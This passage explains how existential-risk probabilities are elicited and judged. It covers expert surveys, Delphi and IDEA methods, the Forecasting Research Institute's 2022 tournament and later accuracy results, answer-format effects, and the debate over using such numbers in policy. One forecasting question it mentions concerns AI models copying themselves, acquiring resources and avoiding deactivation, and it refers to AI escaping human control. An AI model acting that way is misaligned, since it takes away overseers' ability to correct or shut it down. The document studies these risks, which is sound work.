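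Interviews with individuals can also have unrepresentative samples. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, describes a series of interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. Palisade Research, the non-profit that made the series, found the interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative.

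Every well-informed group is selected in a way that can bias its estimates of existential risk. The people who have studied the danger longest may have noticed something that other researchers have missed, but many of them chose the work because they already thought the risk was high. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Averaging the groups' estimates would only hide the choice of how much weight to give each group.

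### Delphi and IDEA

A survey collects each person's first answer, even from someone who has misread the question or doesn't know a relevant fact. Structured elicitation gives people a chance to correct such mistakes before anyone combines their answers. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed during the Cold War, the participants need never meet:

1. Each expert answers the questions separately and gives reasons.
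2. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons without names.
3. The experts revise their answers in light of what they have read.
4. The facilitator repeats the exchange for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing much.

Anonymity makes it easier for experts to disagree with someone famous or to change their minds without embarrassment. It doesn't remove the pressure to move towards the middle, so a narrower range of estimates in the last round may mean that the experts learned from one another, or only that those with outlying estimates gave in to that pressure.

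*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applied the method to 24 categories of AI risk, with 272 experts. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the study ran three rounds in late 2025, and the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. But the study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. An event could qualify through financial losses alone, so these figures aren't comparable with Ord's.

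The experts did not agree on priorities. Each chose the three kinds of risk that worried them most, and the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of lists. Over-reliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among their concerns but twentieth for severity. Experts rated severity only in the fields they knew but could choose their top concerns from the full list, so the mismatch may come from people worrying about risks outside their expertise.

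The IDEA protocol adds a conversation. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

1. **Investigate.** Each participant studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, in that order, so that the best guess doesn't anchor the range.
2. **Discuss.** Participants see one another's anonymous estimates and talk through the differences with a facilitator, sharing evidence and checking that they all understand the question in the same way.
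3. **Estimate.** Each participant privately gives a second set of values.
4. **Aggregate.** The organiser combines these mathematically, usually by averaging, and the group never has to agree on a number.

The second step would have helped with several of the surveys above. A facilitator could have asked the summit attendees whether a future run by friendly AI systems counted as disempowerment, and told AI researchers about the gap between their answers about tasks and their answers about occupations. Organisers can also give more weight to participants who do well on test questions with known answers, though skill at those may not carry over to forecasting human extinction. Discussion can't add evidence that no participant has. If the participants have all read the same few books, discussion may only make them more confident in what they already believed.

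Even a good procedure needs experts who are willing to answer. When David Manheim interviewed infectious-disease specialists about the risk of an extreme pandemic, they at first rejected the question. An expert who refuses may think the event is impossible, which is an estimate close to zero and belongs in the average. Or the expert may think no one can honestly give a number, which is an objection to having an average at all. A questionnaire records both as a blank, as Sandberg and Bostrom's did in 2008, but an interviewer can ask why the expert refused.

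## Running a forecasting tournament and scoring it

People who answer a survey about extinction face no penalty for being careless or wrong. The organisers of a forecasting tournament ask for probabilities of precisely defined events, wait for the outcomes and reward accuracy. Philip Tetlock, who ran such tournaments on world politics, used the term "superforecasters" for people with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts, usually of events less than two years away. In 2022 he and his colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) adapted the method to human extinction in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

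Tournaments often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 80% to an event that happens scores 0.04, and someone who gives it 50% scores 0.25. On average, people do best under this rule by stating what they believe.

The rule is almost useless for extinction. If humanity dies out, nobody will be alive to receive a prize. If it survives to 2100, a person who gave extinction a 1% chance scores 0.0001 and a person who gave it 6% scores 0.0036. That difference is tiny, and the scores come 78 years after the forecast. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) acknowledged in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to the subject because feedback is slow and good short-term indicators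 are hard to find.

### Stages and payments

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Bridget Williams, in a post written with FRI, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar, in another FRI post, reverses these numbers, but she also reports AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, more than the 80 she counts, so Williams's count must be right. The experts typically worked on these risks in universities, research laboratories or think tanks.

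Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes four stages:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. Everyone could then revise.
3. The organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, who debated and revised again.
4. Each merged team saw the forecasts and arguments of other teams, and its members could revise a last time.

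There were 59 questions, many of which asked about several dates. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. The organisers used a different reward for each kind of work:

- **Forecasts for 2024 and 2030:** prizes for accuracy, payable after those dates.
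- **Forecasts for later dates:** rewards for correctly predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, a method called reciprocal scoring.
- **Written arguments:** prizes for explanations that helped other people forecast better.

Reciprocal scoring rewards participants for predicting other people's answers, which the organisers can observe at once, instead of an outcome that nobody can observe yet. If well-informed people tend towards the truth, a participant trying to predict their answers has a reason to work out what the evidence supports. But a participant who simply knows the group's opinions will also score well, even if the group is wrong. Participants also earned nothing directly from their own forecasts for 2100.

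### The forecasts for 2100

FRI defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. It is unclear whether any past event would qualify. Genghis Khan's conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's people, but over decades, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. FRI counted humanity as extinct if the population fell below 5,000. Neither definition covers a permanent collapse or dystopia that leaves more people alive, so the extinction forecasts should be lower than Toby Ord's figures for existential catastrophe even if everyone agreed about the dangers.

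These are the median forecasts from the end of the tournament:

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| An engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 10.25% | 4% |
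| Another pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 8.14% | 3.62% |

The experts gave higher figures in every row. Their figures were about twice the superforecasters' for a catastrophe from any cause, six times for extinction and eight times for extinction from AI. Both groups expected nearly all of the AI risk to come after 2030. For extinction from AI by that year, the superforecasters' median was 1 in a million and the experts' was 1 in 5,000.

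A fuller list of the superforecasters' medians shows how much the ranking of sources depends on the severity of the event:

| Source | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Ord's existential catastrophe by 2120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 10% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Non-anthropogenic causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 0.01% |
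| *All causes* | 9.05% | 1% | 16.7% |

Superforecasters considered nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill nearly everyone. The written arguments help explain this difference. Several teams argued that reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people would be hard, since about two million live in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand belong to tribes without outside contact. Some thought an AI system would have no reason to hunt such people down. Others replied that it might destroy the conditions for human life as a side effect of pursuing something else, or invent weapons nobody had thought of.

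Ord and the superforecasters disagree about how AI and engineered pandemics compare with nuclear war. Ord's figure for AI is a hundred times his figure for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' ratio is about five. Ord considered engineered pandemics 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, and the superforecasters considered them about a seventh as dangerous. Hadshar writes that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between risks, with AI about ten times as dangerous as nuclear weapons and nuclear weapons about ten times as dangerous as natural causes, but their figures don't support the first ratio.

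The pathogen figures in this second table deserve less weight than the others because participants answered only once and did not debate their answers in teams. FRI asked these questions in a separate survey after the tournament because its funders worried that discussing biological weapons might spread dangerous ideas.

### AI's apparent share

Dividing the median for AI by the median for all causes gives what looks like AI's share of the risk:

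| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 3 ÷ 6 = 50% | 0.38 ÷ 1 = 38% |
| Catastrophe | 12 ÷ 20 = 60% | 2.13 ÷ 9.05 = 24% |

The same division gives AI a 60% share in Ord's table (10 ÷ 16.7). The experts' 50% is somewhat lower, and their estimate of the total risk is only about a third of his. But none of these four percentages is the share a typical participant had in mind. The experts' figures for AI come from the 29 or 30 AI experts in the tournament, while their figures for all causes come from experts in every field. If AI experts rate the danger from AI higher than the other experts do, the division overstates AI's share.

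Even when the same people answer both questions, the median of one answer divided by the median of the other isn't the median share. Three invented participants can reproduce the experts' medians exactly:

| Participant | Extinction from AI | Extinction from any cause | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 30% | 10% |
| B | 1% | 6% | 17% |
| C | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| **Median** | **3%** | **6%** | **17%** |

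The ratio of the medians is 50%, but the median share is 17%, and no participant puts the share near 50%. The two figures differ because one person gave the median estimate for AI (A) and another gave the median estimate for the total (B). In the real tournament, people who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear and biological risks. This makes such an extreme mismatch less likely, but a smaller one is still possible.

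The superforecasters' medians also don't add up. Their medians for five separate causes of extinction sum to 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave for all causes. AI accounts for 38% of the 1% but 81% of the 0.47%. Medians need not add up, and some participants may have had other dangers in mind, so neither total is clearly the right denominator. To find AI's share, an analyst would have to calculate it for each participant and then take the median.

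FRI also asked participants how they would divide resources. Both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of the time of 100 new researchers, although superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody yet spent anything on these risks, the superforecasters gave nuclear weapons the largest share in the final survey. Hadshar suggests they thought AI was underfunded at the time but should still receive less in total than nuclear weapons. Deciding where to spend additional money therefore requires some estimate of what others already spend, as well as a forecast of the risk.

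### Why the groups did not converge

The organisers had hoped that four months of argument would bring the two groups closer together. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group moved the other much, even though participants were paid for persuasive arguments. People who weigh evidence by Bayes' theorem should move closer to agreement when they share what they know. Karger and colleagues favour the explanation that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no outcome was likely to prove them wrong soon.

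They support this with two findings. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. A sincere expectation that the danger will come late could also explain the first finding, but it less easily explains the second.

Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for replies from team-mates who were "mostly anonymous usernames". Another doubted that written comments could resolve such complicated disagreements and would have preferred calls. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, wrote that the organisers had spread the debate too thinly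 across the 59 questions. He noticed no one with substantial expertise in machine learning in the part of the tournament he saw.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested this complaint in a later study of 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. The worried group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Luisa Rodriguez in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that by the end they understood one another's arguments but had hardly changed their minds. Poor engagement may have made the tournament worse, but it probably wasn't the main reason for the disagreement.

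The 22 also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. On average, they expected the best of these questions to narrow the gap between their estimates by only about one percentage point, from an initial 25 or so. One question was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%.

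The two sides agreed on a good deal despite their different headline figures. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The worried group gave a 40% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction and the loss of at least half the population, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing, and the sceptics' figure of 0.12% does not mean that they consider AI safe.

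### How the sample may have affected the results

About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, according to a reader's comment on the announcement that quoted FRI's full report. Attending a meetup doesn't make someone a member of the movement, but the difference between the two groups is large. Tetlock's team had advertised for participants on the EA Forum, with an endorsement from Will MacAskill, and invited anyone who had studied existential risk "formally or informally".

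We can't tell from these percentages how far the movement's views raised the experts' median. About 34 of the 80 experts had attended a meetup, and if all 80 answered, about 40 put extinction at 6% or more. Those 40 could include all 34 meetup-goers, in which case only about six of the other 46 experts gave such a high figure, and the median for those 46 was lower, perhaps far lower. Or the meetup-goers may have answered much like everyone else. We would need separate medians for the two groups to know how much their answers differed.

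The nuclear forecasts suggest that the experts weren't just repeating the movement's best-known numbers. Their median for extinction from nuclear weapons, 0.55%, is more than five times Ord's figure for existential catastrophe from nuclear war, even though his definition covers more than extinction. This is only weak evidence about their AI forecasts, since many people in the movement do give high estimates for AI.

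Participants also selected themselves by staying or dropping out. One commenter on the announcement gave the dropout rates as 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. That is speculation, but when half of a group leaves, its median forecast may reflect who had the patience for the task.

### Which group forecast better by 2025

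Whether a policy looks wise can depend on whether one uses the experts' forecasts or the superforecasters'. Clancy, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who called the tournament's forecasts the "gold standard" for biological catastrophe, used them to ask whether faster scientific progress would do more good than harm. Science makes people healthier and richer but may also help someone design a deadly virus. He estimated that the experts' forecasts implied a yearly risk of extinction 140 times as high as the superforecasters' did. In one version of his model, faster science is a mistake on the experts' figures if humanity's future is worth more than a hundred years of present welfare, but on the superforecasters' figures only if it is worth vastly more than that.

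Reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predict others' answers, offered an early test. In both groups, people with better scores gave lower estimates of risk. For extinction from AI by 2100, the median was 0.088% among the best fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the best fifth of experts, compared with 3% for experts overall. But the 0.24% figure comes from only five people. Superforecasters had better scores as a group only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom may have discussed such questions together for years. The two groups predicted experts' answers about equally well.

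By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 questions against real outcomes. It counted 172 questions in all, apparently treating different dates as separate questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports a statistically insignificant difference of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups, roughly the gap between a median performer and one slightly above the median.

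Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability each assigned to what actually happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
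| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI reaches gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| *Average* | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off than the superforecasters. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the experts had forecast 600,000 tonnes and the superforecasters 320,000.

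Participants easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individually they failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. That was enough to give weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

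This is a good reason to prefer a group's median to one person's guess on short-term questions. But the advantage depends on individual errors cancelling out, and nearly everyone erred in the same direction on AI.

### What short-term accuracy can show about 2100

FRI compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their long-term forecasts. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of existential risk than the least accurate. The test therefore gives little support for favouring the superforecasters' 1% because of their track record, or the experts' 6% because they were less wrong about AI.

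Accuracy on these questions did not show which estimate to trust, but that does not mean the two estimates are equally good. Most of the questions concerned small changes over two or three years, which a person can forecast well by assuming that the near future will resemble the recent past. Much of the disagreement between the groups is about whether that assumption holds for AI.

The superforecasters' poor record on AI might be a reason to raise their estimate of extinction risk, and their answers to another question suggest by how much. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour cheaply had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for human extinction by 2100 was 1% under this assumption, while their median for extinction from AI without it was 0.225%. The experts' corresponding medians were 6%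 and 2%. So even if the superforecasters had expected such AI by 2070, they would still have given a lower risk than the experts gave without assuming it. Most of the gap comes from the groups' different views of what advanced AI would do, and benchmark scores have not tested those views.

Humanity's survival to 2100 wouldn't settle the matter either. It would favour the superforecasters' 1% over the experts' 6% by a ratio of only 0.99 to 0.94, or about 1.05 to 1. Someone who began undecided would need 58 independent questions with the same two forecasts, all ending without a disaster, to favour the superforecasters by 20 to 1. The tournament could not provide that many independent tests of extinction. Karger himself cautions that nobody yet knows how to obtain reliable forecasts of very unlikely events. In a survey of the public, answers changed enormously when people gave odds instead of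 percentages.

The forecasts also predate the release of ChatGPT, although when FRI asked a few participants again in May 2023, most did not want to change their answers. FRI has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey about AI. For its fifth round, published in February 2026, FRI asked superforecasters when AI would overtake them on a forecasting benchmark, a separate question from whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The forecasting company Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that FRI's blog post left out nuances in the full report.

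The next large set of tournament questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities, exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, so a yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1. Either answer would be evidence about the speed of AI progress. The 2030 results will also let FRI check whether people who forecast well over eight years hold different views about extinction from those who forecast well over two.

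## Testing whether an estimate is valid

An estimate of existential risk is valid if it measures the risk it is meant to measure. Nobody can check this directly because the true risk can't be observed, but indirect tests can expose a bad method. A reliable method gives similar answers when it is repeated, when the question is reworded, or when other people are asked. A calibrated method gives probabilities that match how often the predicted events happen, which can be checked only where outcomes are known. Selection can also bias an estimate, if people ended up in the sample because of the answer they were likely to give.

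### Changing the answer format

Estimates stay fairly stable when survey organisers repeat the same question, as AI Impacts did in its first three surveys, but they can shift far more when the question changes.

Alongside its 2022 tournament, FRI surveyed 912 college graduates, who Williams notes came largely from Britain and the United States. When FRI asked for percentages, their median estimates fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. FRI then gave people from the same sample ten events of known probability, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and this time asked them to fill in the blank in "1 in X".

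| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after examples | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| From AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

The respondents had learned nothing new about extinction, so at least one set of answers must be very wrong. FRI changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which change mattered more. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger describes a follow-up in which FRI removed the least likely examples. Several people then chose the lowest probability still on the list, so their answers depended on where FRI ended it. They may have had no sense of very small numbers, or they may have used the bottom of the list to mean "very unlikely".

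The lower answers are not necessarily the right ones. People rarely use percentages below 1%, so asking for a percentage may push answers up, while examples such as lightning may push them down. Examples can also make an estimate more accurate. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she raised her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. This was only one person answering one question, but it shows that a comparison can raise an estimate as well as lower it.

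When Karger gave the interview, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had not yet tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. An FRI employee, commenting on the institute's announcement, expected it to affect them less, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Another commenter replied that a much smaller effect would still matter. If the second format lowered the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction from AI by a factor of 1,000, it would be about 1 in 260,000.

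### How far respondents disagree

A median can also hide wide disagreement among forecasters. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, 2024) cites the tournament's forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100. A quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less and another quarter gave 12% or more, so the middle half spanned a 48-fold range. Among superforecasters, the top quarter of forecasts started at only 1%.

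The most extreme answers are much further apart. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal reports that AI experts' answers for the next few years ran from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. In an earlier analysis of individual responses that FRI had published, titotal found that the highest superforecaster answer for extinction from AI by 2100 was 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of exactly zero. The AI experts' answers for 2100 were closer together, with all but two of the 29 between roughly 1 in 1,000 and near certainty.

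The 100-billion-fold range overstates the practical disagreement. Someone who answers 1 in a million and someone who answers 1 in a trillion probably both mean that the danger isn't worth worrying about. The difference does matter to someone who multiplies the probability by the value of an enormous future, because the first answer could justify a million times as much spending as the second. The 48-fold range among the middle half of experts matters for ordinary decisions too.

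Experts and superforecasters agreed much more closely where they had data. For extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, both groups gave a median of about 0.004%. Karger takes this as evidence that the experts weren't simply more alarmed about everything. The same survey can therefore be reasonably reliable for asteroids but unreliable for AI.

### What a test of calibration would need

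A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about one in six of the days to which she gave a 1 in 6 chance of rain. Toby Ord's 1 in 6 for existential catastrophe covers one century, and nobody will be able to collect a few hundred comparable centuries and count the catastrophes. The alternative is to score forecasters on substitute questions. Useful substitutes would have to meet four conditions:

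- The answers arrive within a few years.
- Forecasters who disagree about extinction also disagree about the substitute.
- The outcome bears on the long-term risk.
- Many of the questions concern unlikely events, since skill with probabilities near 50% may not extend to those near zero.

Near-term questions about AI meet the first condition but have mostly failed the second. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found little difference between the median short-term forecasts of the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried. FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reported that even its best questions were expected to close little of the gap between participants' risk estimates.

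Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare events from a track record. They imagine one forecaster who gives the true probability of every event and a second who does the same but never goes below 1%, and so greatly overstates the chance of very rare events. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a trillion questions to be 95% sure that the first forecaster got the better Brier score. It would take about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

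That conclusion is too strong. Their numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in which questions each one gets outweighs a tiny difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under either score. If every event had a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 would be enough. A simpler check works for someone who gives 1% to everything that sounds far-fetched. If 1% were right, the chance that none of 300 independent events would happen is only about 5%, so if none happened, that would suggest the forecaster's figures are too high.

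Karger and his colleagues ask people about rare causes of death whose frequency is known, and compare different ways of asking. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers. Karger would then move on to harder questions, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person fifty years from now, where the past rate is a less certain guide.

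This could correct the kind of error found in the "1 in X" experiment. It couldn't distinguish a forecaster who is right to say one in a million from one who should have said one in a billion, because that would take millions of questions. It also wouldn't show that someone who is good at judging deaths from lightning is good at judging whether AI will escape human control. This last limitation is the hardest to overcome, because there are no outcomes that could show whether the skill carries over.

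### Who studies a risk, and what they feel able to answer

People who think a danger is negligible seldom spend their careers on it. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people consider an argument that some technology could end humanity, and 900 put the risk at 0.1% while 100 put it at 10%. Half of those who said 10% go on to work in the field, as do one in a hundred of the others. The field then has 50 members who say 10% and nine who say 0.1%, so its median estimate is 10%, a hundred times the median of the original 1,000.

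The example shows that agreement within the field is weak evidence, because it partly reflects who joined. The 100 may still have been right, and nobody in the example is dishonest or careless. Readers can add to this selection effect by listening only to people who have studied a risk for years, which excludes most of those who looked at it, judged it small and turned to something else.

Selection can also work in the opposite direction. Karger suggests that the experts most worried about AI or pandemics may have been too busy trying to prevent a catastrophe to join a months-long tournament. Three superforecasters told him they were declining to take part because they thought the experts were wrong. Their absence would have raised the superforecasters' median. He warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' estimates, since both could be too high or both too low.

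Those who do answer may adjust their figures to suit their audience. Narayanan and Kapoor think that, among people who work on AI safety, a high estimate has become a way to show commitment to the cause. A civil servant or professor faces the opposite pressure. One who privately believes 40% might say 10%, because the higher figure may sound unhinged and damage their standing. No study has measured the size of either effect.

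A wish to sound modest can also make an estimate too high. titotal imagines a man who knows little about supervolcanoes and is asked for the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next fifty years. He thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% confident that nothing will happen, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes his answer about 700 times too high. People with no firm view may settle on something like 5% for any danger if very high figures sound hysterical to them and very low ones sound arrogant.

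People may adopt a figure that a well-known person has published. Deferring to someone who knows more can be reasonable, but a later survey would then count one judgement many times. Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other people's answers, could make this worse because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, forecasters in a later tournament can start from the published medians of the first. If the later estimates were closer together, that might be only because the forecasters had all read the same report.

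### The case against using the numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

One way to test an estimate is to count past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, called a reference class. The choice of class is always partly a judgement, but for car accidents it may change the answer by only about 20%. For AI, people have proposed reference classes such as the extinction of other animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these gives the chance that someone builds a system far more capable than people, or that people then lose control of it.

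A large record of past events doesn't always make an estimate reliable. titotal extrapolated from more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over about fifty years to an attack that kills everyone on Earth, and got a chance of 3 in a billion over the next fifty years. Using a similar method, Millett and Snyder-Beattie got 1.4 in a million a year for biological attacks alone, or about 7 in 100,000 over fifty years. Biological attacks are a small subset of terrorist attacks, yet their estimated risk is more than 20,000 times as high, and titotal doesn't believe the lower figure either.

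The second way is to deduce the risk from a theory. This method suits asteroids, because astronomers know how the frequency of impacts falls with size, and physicists can work out from nuclear tests how much energy would throw up enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. No accepted theory describes how AI will develop or how governments will respond. Some forecasters have assumed that a system as capable as a person would need about as much computation as a human brain. Even if true, that assumption would help predict only when such a system might arrive, not whether people could control it.

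The remaining basis for an estimate is subjective judgement. Even a good record of forecasting elections or wars is little evidence of skill at forecasting extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor read the written arguments from the tournament and found much the same speculation as in other people's discussions of superintelligent AI. In their view, the forecasters had no special evidence to make their hunches better than anyone else's.

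They object to governments using forecasts of existential risk to restrict people's freedom, for instance by banning the open release of AI models. They argue that a government owes its citizens reasons they could accept, and that a forecaster's belief isn't such a reason. They don't claim that it is meaningless to give a probability to a unique event, and they don't object to using such forecasts in research or private decisions. Because they place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, they pay little attention to ways forecasters might underestimate the risk.

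Narayanan and Kapoor's argument undermines confidence in low estimates as much as in high ones, as a reader objected in the comments. They write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, but this is also a judgement about an unprecedented future, with no reference class or accepted theory behind it. Their argument is a reason not to restrict AI development only for someone who already agrees with them about which side has the burden of proof.

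Another reader doubted that a government needs a total probability, because judging a policy requires knowing how much it would lower the risk. For asteroids, one can estimate the risk if nobody tries to deflect them, then estimate how much deflection would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. Two people who both put the risk from AI at 10% may therefore disagree widely about how much a new law would reduce it.

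Later evidence has mostly supported the claim that track records can't settle whether the estimates are valid. Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone who insisted on using the tournament's figures to prefer the superforecasters', but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate. After those results came out, titotal went further than Narayanan and Kapoor and called the estimates more likely to confuse than to inform.

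A dispute in November 2025 concerned a more basic kind of validity. FRI had reported that experts on its AI panel gave a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that "rapid" best described events. Someone could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. After critics pointed this out, FRI changed its wording.

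### What defenders of the numbers reply

Molly Hickman's *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor within weeks. Hickman worked at the forecasting site Metaculus and had co-written the main paper on the tournament. She argued that probabilities are useful even for unique, long-range events, and that they help hold people accountable for their predictions. This is a good argument for forecasting AI progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor also support, but a much weaker one for forecasting extinction, because nobody will be able to score those forecasts.

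A better argument for using numbers is that words hide disagreement. An expert who puts a risk at 12% and a superforecaster who puts it at 0.4% can both call it "significant". Mandel and Irwin (2023) tested how well 1,202 people understood probability terms for which an organisation had set numerical meanings. People's interpretations matched those meanings better when they saw numbers, with or without the words, than when they saw words alone. Numbers also helped them tell low probabilities from high ones.

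But Mandel and Irwin tested whether people understand a number, not whether it is correct. Even a clear number can mean different things to different people. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI while putting the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which officials then interpret as vague fears again.

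Defenders also argue that people who refuse to give a probability still make decisions that imply one. Suppose a policy costs $100 billion and would cut the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth. If a government values each of eight billion lives at $10 million, the benefits exceed the cost once the risk is above about 1 in 80,000. A government that rejects the policy purely because of its cost is acting as if the risk were below that threshold. The experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are far above it, while the public's second answer, 1 in 30 million, is far below it.

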